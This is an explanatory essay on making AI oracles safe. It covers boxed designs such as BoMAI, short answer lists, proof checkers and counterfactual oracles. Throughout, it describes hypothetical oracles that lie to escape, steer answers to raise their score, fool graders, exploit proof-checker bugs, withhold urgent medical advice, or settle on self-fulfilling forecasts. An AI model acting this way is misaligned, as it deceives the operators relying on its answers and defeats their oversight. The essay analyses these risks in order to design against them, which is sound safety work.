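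Another commenter on *Contest* described how an oracle could exploit this. Suppose a dangerous AI is about to appear elsewhere and would give the oracle the maximum reward if it took over. If one of the approved options would lead people to stop that AI, the oracle has a reason to recommend a different one. Every answer on the list might look harmless to a reviewer. The scenario is speculative and requires an oracle with great foresight, but Armstrong and O'Rourke's assumptions allow for one. A short list is much more convincing as a safeguard when the episode lasts a week and the reviewers understand what each answer will lead to.

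### A sealed room instead of a short list

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a design called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It lets an AI write whole messages and relies on the end of the episode to make the AI safe. "Myopic" means the AI tries to maximise its reward for the current episode only.

The computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. The AI prints text on a screen, and the operator enters replies and rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to open the room's only door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the AI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The operator can then leave. The next episode starts only when an operator begins it and the door locks again.

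The AI might be able to persuade the operator to do things in the outside world, but its rewards for the episode are fixed before the operator does them. Even control of every bank in the world would not raise its score. The AI is in the same position as the chess robot whose operator flips the switch only after the hundredth game.

This only works if no information can leave the room while the door is shut. Cohen and colleagues propose a building in which the operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and another concrete box with a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The operator enters text by interrupting laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation, killing the operator. Cohen and colleagues consider this risk much lower than that of working as a coal miner. They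 also consider whether someone outside could track the operator's movements through the neutrinos that the operator's body blocks, but dismiss this because a person blocks only about one every few years. They think a large company could afford such a building.

Cohen and colleagues point out a remaining gap in their argument. The AI has to learn how its world works, and it plans using whichever hypothesis currently seems most probable. One hypothesis is that its reward is the number the operator enters, and another is that its reward is the number stored in a certain part of the computer's memory. The two make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But an AI that acts on the memory hypothesis has a reason to trick the operator into starting events in the outside world that end with someone changing the stored number.

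Cohen and colleagues respond by penalising hypotheses that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. A hypothesis that needs ℓ memory cells gets a starting weight proportional to βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, ten extra cells reduce the starting weight by a factor of 1,024. A hypothesis that tracks only the room should need less memory than one that also tracks events outside, so the penalty favours the hypothesis the designers want.

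Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the AI will plan only with "benign" hypotheses from some episode onwards approaches 1. In a benign hypothesis, an episode's rewards don't depend on outside events that the AI's actions in that episode cause. They also prove that the AI will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses the actions in some episodes while the AI is learning, but does so less and less often.

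The proof rests on three main assumptions:

- The AI's hypotheses include a correct description of the world.
- Any sufficiently accurate hypothesis that isn't benign needs more memory than the correct one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The first assumption makes the design impossible to run, because the AI would have to simulate the whole world along with a huge number of alternatives. The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at successful AI agents for ten simulated control tasks and found that larger tasks generally went with larger neural networks, but there were exceptions, including two tasks of the same size that used networks with widths of 400 and 1,600. The comparison is also between different tasks, whereas the assumption is about different descriptions of the same room. Cohen and colleagues present the comparison only as a sign that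 the assumption is testable.

Another important limit, indicated by the word "asymptotically" in the title, is that the theorem guarantees good behaviour only eventually, with no bound on how long that takes. Cohen and colleagues expect the AI to learn very early that an open door means no more reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That is plausible, but they haven't proved it, and an AI that became safe only after a million episodes could do a lot of damage before then.

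Even a perfect version of this AI would have a reason to be convincing instead of correct. If a researcher asks it for a new cancer drug, nobody can run a trial before the door opens, so the AI gets the most reward by proposing something that sounds right. The low-bandwidth oracle in the stock example at least has to wait for the market to show whether it was right. The AI also has a reason to avoid answers that would make the operator open the door. If the operator develops chest pain and asks whether to call an ambulance, a truthful "yes" ends the episode, and the AI loses its remaining rewards.

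Cohen and colleagues think people could tolerate this sort of deception. The researcher can test the drug outside, find that it doesn't work, return with colleagues who now understand the problem better, and ask the AI for the best argument against its next proposal. This is reasonable when a failure does little harm and is easy to notice. It is less reassuring if the operator leaves with a false idea that spreads or does harm before anyone finds the mistake, even though the AI gained nothing from the harm.

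### Eight acne treatments in Utah

A far simpler medical AI already works from a short list. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah has allowed an AI from the company Nolla Health to write first-time prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by physicians. The pilot began on 5 October 2026 and runs for a year. This AI is not expected to try to escape, so the case is mainly useful for studying how well a short list guards against ordinary mistakes.

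In a pilot in one state, patients fill in a medical questionnaire and photograph their face. An AI scores the acne, chooses a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), it can choose from eight medicines, all applied to the skin. If it picks exactly one, its choice carries 3 bits of information. Doctors check its work less closely as the pilot goes on.

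| Patients | What a physician reviews | When |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription | Before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Every prescription | Weekly, after it has gone out |
| All later patients | At least 10% of prescriptions | Monthly |

The list rules out the worst errors. Even if the AI misread every photograph, it couldn't prescribe an opioid or isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects. The most likely side effects of the approved creams and gels are redness, dryness and peeling, and pharmacies sell some of these products without a prescription. This protection doesn't depend on how the AI works or how well its developers trained it, which is the main attraction of a list.

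But the AI can still choose the wrong cream. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that, by the company's own count, the AI agreed with doctors more than 96 per cent of the time in internal tests. If that rate held in the pilot, a doctor would disagree with fewer than 16 of the 400 prescriptions in the second stage. Some of those disagreements wouldn't be mistakes, since doctors also disagree with each other. In the third stage, suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and a doctor would have written 40 of them differently. A random check of 10 per cent would find about four. That would give the state a rough idea of the error rate, but the other 36 patients would keep using the cream they were given.

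The list also doesn't ensure that a patient belongs in the pilot. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the agreement excludes severe acne and people who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system, among others. These exclusions work only if the patient fills in the questionnaire correctly and the AI recognises what is in the photographs. A cream that is safe for acne may be useless for a rash that only looks like acne, and may delay the right treatment.

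Utah therefore also relies on other safeguards. Nolla has to report harmful reactions to the state within 24 hours and disclose how often its AI agrees with the reviewing doctors. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients also have weekly check-ins, and the company refers those who aren't improving to a clinician. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, is still opposed. He thinks an AI that practises medicine alone should meet the same high standards as a human and doubts that it can.

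Officials can also change a list after objections. In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic used AI to renew prescriptions that doctors had already written. The state's medical licensing board protested that the pilot put residents at risk. HealthDay reports that the state kept the programme but removed two drugs from the list.

The list of allowed answers can also grow. Nolla is exploring birth control, and its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, hopes to treat acne patients from the age of 13. Some birth control pills carry a small risk of blood clots, so a wrong choice from a list that included them could do much more harm than a few days of peeling skin.

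## Which answers can be checked before anyone relies on them?

If an AI has to choose from a short list of answers, people must review every answer on the list before they ask the question. For some questions, they can let the AI answer freely and check only the answer it gives. Suppose someone asks an oracle for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Finding 83 and 97 may take many divisions, but checking them takes one multiplication. That multiplication exposes a wrong pair whether the oracle gave it by mistake or as part of an attempt to escape.

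Questions that are hard to answer but easy to check are good ones to ask an oracle that nobody trusts. People then have to trust the checker instead of the AI, and the check has to finish before anyone acts on the answer.

### Checking a random sample

Most answers take more work to check than a multiplication. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest checking a random sample. For example, an oracle might read 100,000 hospital scans, and specialists might re-examine 1,000 of them at random and find no mistakes. If a share p of the answers is wrong, the chance of a clean sample is about (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. For p = 0.3 per cent, that is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The specialists can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3 per cent.

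This is a good way to measure ordinary mistakes, although it still allows for almost 300 wrong answers among the 100,000, but it is unlikely to catch a deliberate lie. An oracle would only have to lie once to get one particular politician an unnecessary operation. The specialists re-examine 1 per cent of the scans, so they would miss that lie 99 per cent of the time. To catch it 95 per cent of the time, they would have to check 95,000 scans, which would remove most of the reason for using an oracle.

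A penalty could deter the oracle from lying, but it would have to be very large. If an undetected lie earns the oracle 1 point and the chance of detection is 1%, a penalty of 99 points only makes it indifferent, since 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0. An oracle that expects one lie to let it escape may value that far more than anything the operators can take away.

Sampling also works only if the AI can't tell which answers people will check. If the specialists only re-examine scans that arrive on weekdays, the oracle can answer accurately on those days and lie at the weekend. The operators should wait until all the answers are in, then pick the sample with a random process that the oracle can't predict. Even this fails if some answers are impossible to check and the oracle knows which ones.

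### How a proof checker works

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of every answer. The most prominent tool for this is Lean, a programming language first developed at Microsoft in the early 2010s. A mathematician or an AI states a theorem in code, then writes a proof that derives it from axioms and earlier theorems. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks each step.

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an AI can write the numbers as a = 2m and b = 2n, so that a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is twice a whole number. A proof checker's kernel can confirm the first equality by substitution and the second by the distributive law. If the AI writes 2(m × n) at the end instead, no rule justifies the step, so the kernel rejects the proof. Kleppmann (2025) concludes in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates nonsense here, because the checker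 will force it to try again.

People still have to trust the kernel, but it is far smaller and easier to understand than a language model. They can also check it against versions that programmers have written in other languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

This protection is strong but imperfect. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about sequences of numbers. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers as saying that they pushed a fix one hour after they received the report. According to the July release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious program could have used the bug to "prove" any theorem. The independent checker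 nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the Lean bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. The September notes from Lean (2026) list three more flaws of this kind, which AI adversarial testing had found and the developers had fixed.

An oracle rewarded for passing the checker has an incentive to look for such bugs, and a very capable one might find some people have missed. Running several independent checkers makes the bugs harder to exploit. Programmers can also permanently fix a known flaw in a kernel, which isn't possible with a human guard's vulnerability to clever arguments.

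### Proofs too long to read

Proof checkers can now check solutions to major open problems in mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether smooth motion could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it can, because a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed only by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and writing it in the proof checker Lean and checking it took another 17.

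On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean code, which would take 197 days to read at one line per second without sleeping. The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organisation, the non-profit that develops the language, announced that it had run the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof. A second group, the Mathlib Initiative, reached the same conclusion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*.

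No committee of human reviewers could have checked the Riemann proof. It is very good evidence that people can rely on an answer they could never read, even if they don't trust the system that helped write it.

### From theorems to software

The same method can show that a program has certain safety properties, and a proof can cover every possible input. Developers often look for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on a huge number of automatically generated inputs. Like a random audit, fuzzing can easily miss a single input that crashes the program, because even an input of only ten bytes has 2⁸⁰ possible values, or about 10²⁴.

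Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements, such as "this program never crashes on any input below this size", and wrote the proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the size limit as 64 megabytes. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked the proofs.

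Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, mentions one in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 megabytes of data and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary testing is very unlikely to produce that combination.

These proofs guarantee less than full safety. They cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on a simplified model of one type of chip and of the Linux operating system. An image decoder that never crashes can still show the wrong picture. A verified program also depends on other software that may not have been verified. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fuzzed a verified compression program and found a memory error in the Lean software that runs it.

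### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people meant. For example, "Some mountain is at least as high as every mountain" is a real claim about mountains, but "For every mountain, some mountain is at least as high" is trivial, because every mountain is as high as itself. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which swapping two phrases makes an important theorem about maximum values trivial in the same way. Both versions have valid proofs, so Lean would accept a proof of either.

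A bad translation can make a false claim provable. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an example in which an AI had to translate the incorrect step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" into Lean. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The AI's translation required x to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows logically from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof that the answer is 51. The example comes from *FaithformBench* (2026), which uses the term "silent correction" when an invalid claim becomes a true formal statement.

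In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested how often several AI systems made errors when translating 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2 wrote valid Lean code for 87.2 per cent of the statements, but two AI judges accepted the meaning of only 57.7 per cent. Human reviewers confirmed real errors in most of the 29.5 per cent that were valid code but failed the judges' check, amounting to 23.8 per cent of all statements.

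Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and a further review attributed only four of these rejections to translation errors. This is encouraging for accidental mistakes in textbook mathematics, but much less reassuring if the AI is trying to mislead people. An oracle that writes both the statement and the proof could pick a statement that is easy to prove and easy to misread, so people would again have to trust the oracle.

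People should therefore settle the statement before they ask for a proof. Mathematicians and programmers do this in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean and maintained by Google DeepMind researchers and others. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used the collection's version of the problem with only technical changes, so the company's agents did not get to choose a convenient question.

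Human experts get statements wrong too. Contributors to the collection have corrected 291 statements so far. *h1* (2026) describes a version of the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a well-known problem about shapes, that left out an assumption. Someone has since used Lean to prove that version false.

*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) dismisses automated proofs altogether because of such problems, arguing that mathematicians must first spend days examining the definitions. That work is necessary, but it doesn't justify dismissing every automated proof. A statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, and mathematicians can debate a few pages of definitions but not 17 million lines of code.

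The objection is stronger for software, which is messier than mathematics. Tolmach and Klaus point out that a proof about a model of a program applies to the program only if the model matches it. When researchers asked Claude to model part of the database Etcd, it essentially reproduced a general description from the appendix of a research paper. The resulting model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Someone also has to decide what the program should do, and Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

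### Reading the proof, and using the result

People can check a proof without learning why its result is true. Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they won't fully understand why until somebody simplifies and explains the argument, as Alpöge hopes to do.

It may be safer for people not to read an oracle's proof, though they also learn less that way. If they write the statement to be proved and see only the checker's verdict, they learn only whether the oracle found a valid proof, which is one bit of information. If they study the proof itself, it can convey as much as free text. Any theorem has a vast number of valid proofs, and the checker accepts all of them, so an oracle could choose one for its effect on readers.

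Correct answers can also be dangerous. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the hypothesis has no immediate practical applications, so there is little obvious risk in publishing a proof. But the checker would also accept a proof that a certain input crashes a hospital's software, and an attacker could use that proof before the hospital installed a fix.

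### The narrow oracle that nobody needed

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that an oracle limited to one field, such as the Navier–Stokes equations, would be safer than a general one. The idea is appealing because a system that models fluids but not people would have little ability to persuade a guard to release it.

The AI that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 was a very different system, in which OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a general-purpose model. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and talk to other agents in their group. They sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated them throughout.

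A narrow oracle might have worked, but OpenAI already had a powerful general model, which it tried on all the open Millennium Prize Problems. Building a separate system for fluids would have been extra work. Other developers are likely to face the same choice.

Lean made the answer trustworthy without limiting what the agents knew. But because it checked only the answer, it could not show whether any of the 10,000 agents had misused their tools during those 88 hours. Detecting such misuse requires monitoring and alarms during operation.

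### Questions without a checker

Many questions people would most like to ask a very capable oracle have answers that no proof checker can verify. If a government asks whether to raise the retirement age, people first have to agree on how to weigh the interests of workers, pensioners and taxpayers. Even then, no set of axioms determines how millions of people will respond. A computer can check the arithmetic in a pension plan, but not the assumption that employers will hire 68-year-olds. Questions about strategy have the added difficulty that rivals may change their plans.

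Forecasts are easier to check, but often only when it is too late. A farmer deciding on Tuesday whether to bring in the harvest can't wait to see if it rains on Wednesday. The farmer can look at how accurate the oracle has been in the past, which is useful if its mistakes are accidental. But a good record, like a random audit, doesn't rule out a rare lie. An oracle could be right about the rain for ten years and then lie once about whether a neighbouring country is preparing to attack.

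## Can an oracle be left with no reason to influence its readers?

When people can't check an oracle's answer in time, they can still try to remove its reason to lie by designing its reward so that influencing people never earns it anything. Armstrong and O'Rourke, who also proposed the low-bandwidth oracle, designed the counterfactual oracle for this purpose. It can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best policy is to answer as if nobody will read it.

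### How the counterfactual oracle works

Suppose a grain trader asks an oracle what a tonne of wheat will cost in three months.

1. The oracle gives its answer, which goes into a store where nobody can read it yet.
2. A random draw, which the oracle can't predict, decides whether to hide the answer for good. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. Say it happens once in 100 questions.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operators shut it down. Only then does the trader read the answer.
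4. If there is an erasure, the trader never sees the answer. An automatic judge keeps it for three months, looks up the price of wheat and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

The reward is therefore

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where F is the price, o is the oracle's answer and S is a score for accuracy. I_E equals 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't.

S has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true expectation. The simplest example is the quadratic score, −(F − o)². Suppose wheat is equally likely to cost 200 or 240 euros. An answer of 220 will be wrong by 20 either way, so it scores −400. An answer of 240 scores 0 half the time and −1,600 the other half, an average of −800. In general, the expected score is

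−Var(F) − (E(F) − o)²,

where E(F) is the expected price and Var(F) measures how unpredictable the price is. The second term vanishes when o = E(F).

For a yes/no event, F is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the squared error is called the Brier score. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent has an average Brier score of 0.25. AI developers already use such scoring rules, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses them to train language models as forecasters.

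With erasures, the oracle's expected reward becomes

−P(E) · [Var(F | E) + (E(F | E) − o)²].

The best answer is o = E(F | E), the expected price given that an erasure happens. The oracle can't improve its reward by making the price more predictable, because nobody reads o in an erasure and so o can't affect the price.

Suppose a certain message would persuade the trader to let the oracle out. If the trader reads it, the operators have already given the oracle a score of zero and shut it down. If there is an erasure, nobody reads the message, and the judge gives it a very low score because it forecasts the price badly, so an honest forecast scores higher on average.

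This argument assumes that the oracle values only its reward for the current episode, and the low-bandwidth oracle depends on the same assumption. The argument also assumes that the oracle can't affect the random draw. With the quadratic score, the oracle gets 0 when people read its answer and at most 0 when they don't, so it would prevent erasures if it could. Adding a constant to the score would only make it prefer erasures instead.

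In return, the answer can be as long as the operators like, and they can ask for more than an average. For example, they can ask the oracle to name the horse most likely to win a race and give the probability o that it will win. The judge can then give a reward of o² + (F − o) · 2o, where F is 1 if that horse wins and 0 otherwise. If o is honest, the expected reward is o². Naming a favourite with a 50 per cent chance yields 0.25 on average, while naming a horse with a 30 per cent chance yields 0.09, so the oracle does best by naming the favourite.

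### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 invented companies. If nobody reads the oracle's forecast, company i makes a profit of 26 − i, so the profits run from 25 down to 0. If people read it, investors and customers react, and the company makes 70 per cent of its unread profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and it learned only from erasures.

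The error of its unread forecasts fell to zero. The error of the forecasts that people read did not. Take company 6, which makes 20 if nobody reads the forecast. A fully trained oracle announces 20, and the company then makes 0.7 × 20 + 0.6 × 20 = 26. To be right after the announcement, the oracle would have to announce a number x for which

x = 0.7 × 20 + 0.6x,

which gives x = 35. A forecast of 20 is exactly right about a future in which nobody hears it, and 6 too low for the investors who do.

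The experiment confirms the arithmetic but is a weak test of safety, because a network this small, which can only output a number, could not have manipulated anyone.

### What the erasures cost

If the operators erase one answer in 100, the oracle needs a million episodes to get 10,000 lessons. At one question a minute, day and night, that would take almost two years. Rubi and Johannes also object in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that the training gives up useful information, since the oracle learns nothing from the 99 answers people read.

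The operators can speed this up by asking many questions at once and erasing either all of the answers or none. With 100 questions per episode, 10,000 episodes are enough. The operators could also erase half of all answers, but then they would lose half of what they wanted to know.

Training the oracle on past events takes far fewer resources, because its answers could not have affected them. But Rubi and Johannes point out that past events can't show whether the oracle has learned to predict what happens if nobody reads its answer or what happens including the effects of its answer. Both kinds of oracle would predict the past equally well but behave differently once people started to read their answers. Erasures can distinguish them, so a sensible compromise is to train on history first and use erasures for current questions.

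When an answer is erased, the judge must also still have an outcome to measure. If a hospital asks whether a treatment will work, it must be ready to give the treatment without having read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the quality of the answers people read is limited by how well the erased answers are scored.

### Fooling the judge

In an erasure, only the judge receives the oracle's answer. If the judge is a language model that grades essays, the oracle can get a top score by fooling it, and training will reinforce whatever trick worked. A judge that only subtracts one number from another is much harder to fool. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore restrict the oracle to questions that people can specify completely in advance, including where the judge will look up the result. This restriction answers the objection well, but it rules out questions such as whether to raise the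 retirement age.

Even a simple judge can distort forecasts if it scores them at the wrong time. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that a forecaster that cares less about later rewards will misreport its beliefs even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose the question is whether a volcano will erupt within ten years. The judge can score a "yes" as soon as the volcano erupts but has to wait the full ten years to score a "no". If the chance of an eruption is 50 per cent and the oracle gives the score for a "no" only 80 per cent as much weight as the score for a "yes", its best report is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 56 per cent. The judge can avoid this by always scoring the forecast at the end of the ten years.

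### Asking again, and asking someone else

People who lose an important answer will want to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this because the first oracle could anticipate it. Suppose the operators lose the forecast for company 6, ask a second oracle and read its answer of 20. The company makes 26, and the judge rewards the first oracle for having forecast 26. If the operators train all their oracles this way, the next one to be read will forecast 26, the company will make 0.7 × 20 + 0.6 × 26 = 29.6, and the forecasts will gradually rise towards 35.

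In this example, 35 would be accurate, but the oracles are now learning from a world that reacts to oracles, which the erasures were supposed to prevent. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to ask again in practice, perhaps in different words. A strict rule against asking again would help, but a government that asked about an approaching epidemic would have to accept a 1 per cent chance of getting no answer.

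The same thing can happen without anyone breaking the rule. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. When OpenAI erases its answer, people still read DeepMind's, and vice versa. Each oracle has to predict a world that reacts to the other's forecast, and the two may settle on a self-fulfilling forecast. A single random draw that erased both answers at once would solve this. One laboratory could easily arrange that for its own oracles, but rival companies or countries might not know about each other's.

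Questions answered in text carry a more speculative risk. Suppose someone asks the oracle to predict next year's most influential article on AI safety, and a hostile AI takes over before then. The accurate answer is whatever that AI publishes, which it may have written to manipulate the people who read the forecast today. The oracle would pass the message on without any aim of its own to influence them. The danger depends on how likely such a takeover is, and asking for numbers instead of articles would remove most of the danger.

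### Answers about another world

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, raises a more basic objection. The oracle answers as if nobody will read its answer, so once people do read it, the oracle has described the wrong situation if the outcome depends on what they believe.

How much this matters depends on the question. Tomorrow's rain is the same whether or not anyone reads the forecast. In some cases, people want to know what would happen if no one read the prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes US school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give those pupils extra support. The school wants to know what will happen if it does nothing, which is what a counterfactual oracle would predict. However, the oracle can only learn from cases in which the school doesn't see the forecast, so some pupils who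 need support may not get it.

The objection is much stronger when a founder wants to know whether her company will succeed, because her investors will read the forecast too, and she needs to know what happens after they do.

Rubi and Johannes consider other imaginary worlds for the oracle to predict. In a world without this oracle, people would probably build another one and ask it the same question. A world in which nobody can build an oracle avoids this problem, but it is so unlike ours that many of the answers would be useless. Nobody knows how to train an oracle to predict such a world either, because a random draw can't make it impossible to build oracles for a day.

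### When several answers would come true

A performative prediction changes the likelihood of what it predicts once people read it. Such predictions are common. A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers down other roads, and a gloomy economic forecast can discourage investors. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) argues that every prediction a model makes about people is performative, but that is too strong, because a forecast that nobody acts on doesn't change the outcome.

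Researchers call a forecast a fixed point if it is still correct after people have heard it. For company 6, the only fixed point is 35. Some questions have no fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic in which every forecast makes itself wrong. If the forecast chance of many infections is above 50 per cent, the government orders social distancing and there are few. If it is 50 per cent or lower, the government does nothing and there are many.

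Other questions have several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, in which frightened customers all withdraw their money at once. If the newspaper prints the probability p, the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

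The last term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so each of these forecasts comes true. The AI could honestly print 10 per cent, which calms the customers, or 90 per cent, which scares them. The table shows each forecast's effect on the bank and the AI's expected quadratic score.

| Printed chance of a run | True chance once printed | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | −0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.090 |
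| 60% | 60% | −0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | −0.054 |

The quadratic score gives the AI no reason to prefer a forecast of 10 per cent to one of 90 per cent, although the first saves the bank and the second probably ruins it. The AI gets its highest expected score by printing that a run is certain, which is dishonest because the true chance then rises to only 94.6 per cent. It has this incentive even without a goal of harming banks, because an almost certain run is easier to predict than an uncertain one, and the score rewards predictable outcomes.

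### Can a better score fix this?

The problem in the bank example is common. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. They also show that the error is small when forecasts have little influence. Suppose that raising the forecast by 10 percentage points never moves the true chance by more than 2 points. Under the quadratic score, the error in the best-scoring report is then at most 0.2 times the report's distance from 50 per cent, so a report of 90 per cent could be wrong by up to 8 points.

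For yes/no questions, other scoring rules can make this error as small as the designer likes, but the stakes then vary greatly with the probability. A human forecaster might stand to win or lose millions of dollars for accuracy near 67 per cent but only a few cents near 50 per cent, and an AI trained with such a rule could become very imprecise near 50 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this accuracy has a similar flaw. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

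They also simulated 948 random worlds with five outcomes each. On average, the best-scoring report was about as far from the truth as a report that wrongly moved 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. The worlds were simple, so this is only a rough guide to real ones.

Another approach is to stop the AI from taking its influence into account. The newspaper can print a forecast, see how often runs happen, train the AI to match that frequency, and repeat. The forecasts settle at a fixed point, which the AI never picks for a purpose. But how likely a run is then depends on the starting guess. If the first forecast is 50 per cent, the later ones will drift down to 10, and if it is 70, they will drift up to 90.

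Boeken and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome for each action people might take. For example, the forecast "many infections without social distancing, few with it" can stay true whatever the government decides. For this to work, the forecast must affect the outcome only through the actions it lists.

But conditional forecasts give the oracle a new reason to lie. Suppose treatment A cures 50 per cent of patients and treatment B cures 25 per cent, and a patient will take whichever the oracle rates higher. If the oracle is honest, the patient takes A and the expected quadratic score is −0.25. If the oracle claims that A cures only 20 per cent, the patient takes B, which is easier to predict because it usually fails, and the expected score improves to about −0.19. The lie goes undetected because the patient never tries A.

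Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't solve this problem in general, but they suggest two workarounds. The first is to reward the oracle according to how well things turn out for the patient, but someone must then write down what the patient values, which oracle designers hoped to avoid. The second is to estimate how unpredictable each treatment's outcome is and penalize the oracle only for the rest of its error. This removes the reward for steering patients to B, but it requires at least two observations of each treatment that patients take. A clinic with hundreds of patients can meet that requirement, but a newspaper can't, because it can't observe the same bank failing twice. An oracle scored this way also has no reason to choose one fixed point over another, so it could pick any of the bank's three.

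Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, likewise found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation on yes/no questions. In Chan's model, which includes audits, a simple class of scoring rules avoids the problem.

### Two oracles in competition

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) solves the problem of the two treatments by asking two oracles and rewarding each with its own score minus the other's. If a lie leads the patient to the more predictable treatment, prediction becomes easier for both oracles by the same amount, so the gain cancels out.

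Suppose both oracles forecast that A cures only 20 per cent. The patient takes B, both score about −0.19, and each receives a net reward of 0. If one oracle switches to the honest figure of 50 per cent, Hudson's patient takes A, because he believes the more favourable forecast for each treatment. The honest oracle scores −0.25 and the other scores −0.34, so after subtraction the honest one gains 0.09 and the other loses 0.09. The shared lie is unstable because either oracle can gain by exposing it. They can't both gain by colluding, since their rewards always add up to zero.

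Hudson proves that competition of this kind leads the patient to the best treatment. People make the choice themselves, so they don't have to tell the oracles what they value. Hudson also proves that any scheme with these properties that treats all outcomes alike must be zero-sum, so developers are unlikely to arrive at one by accident.

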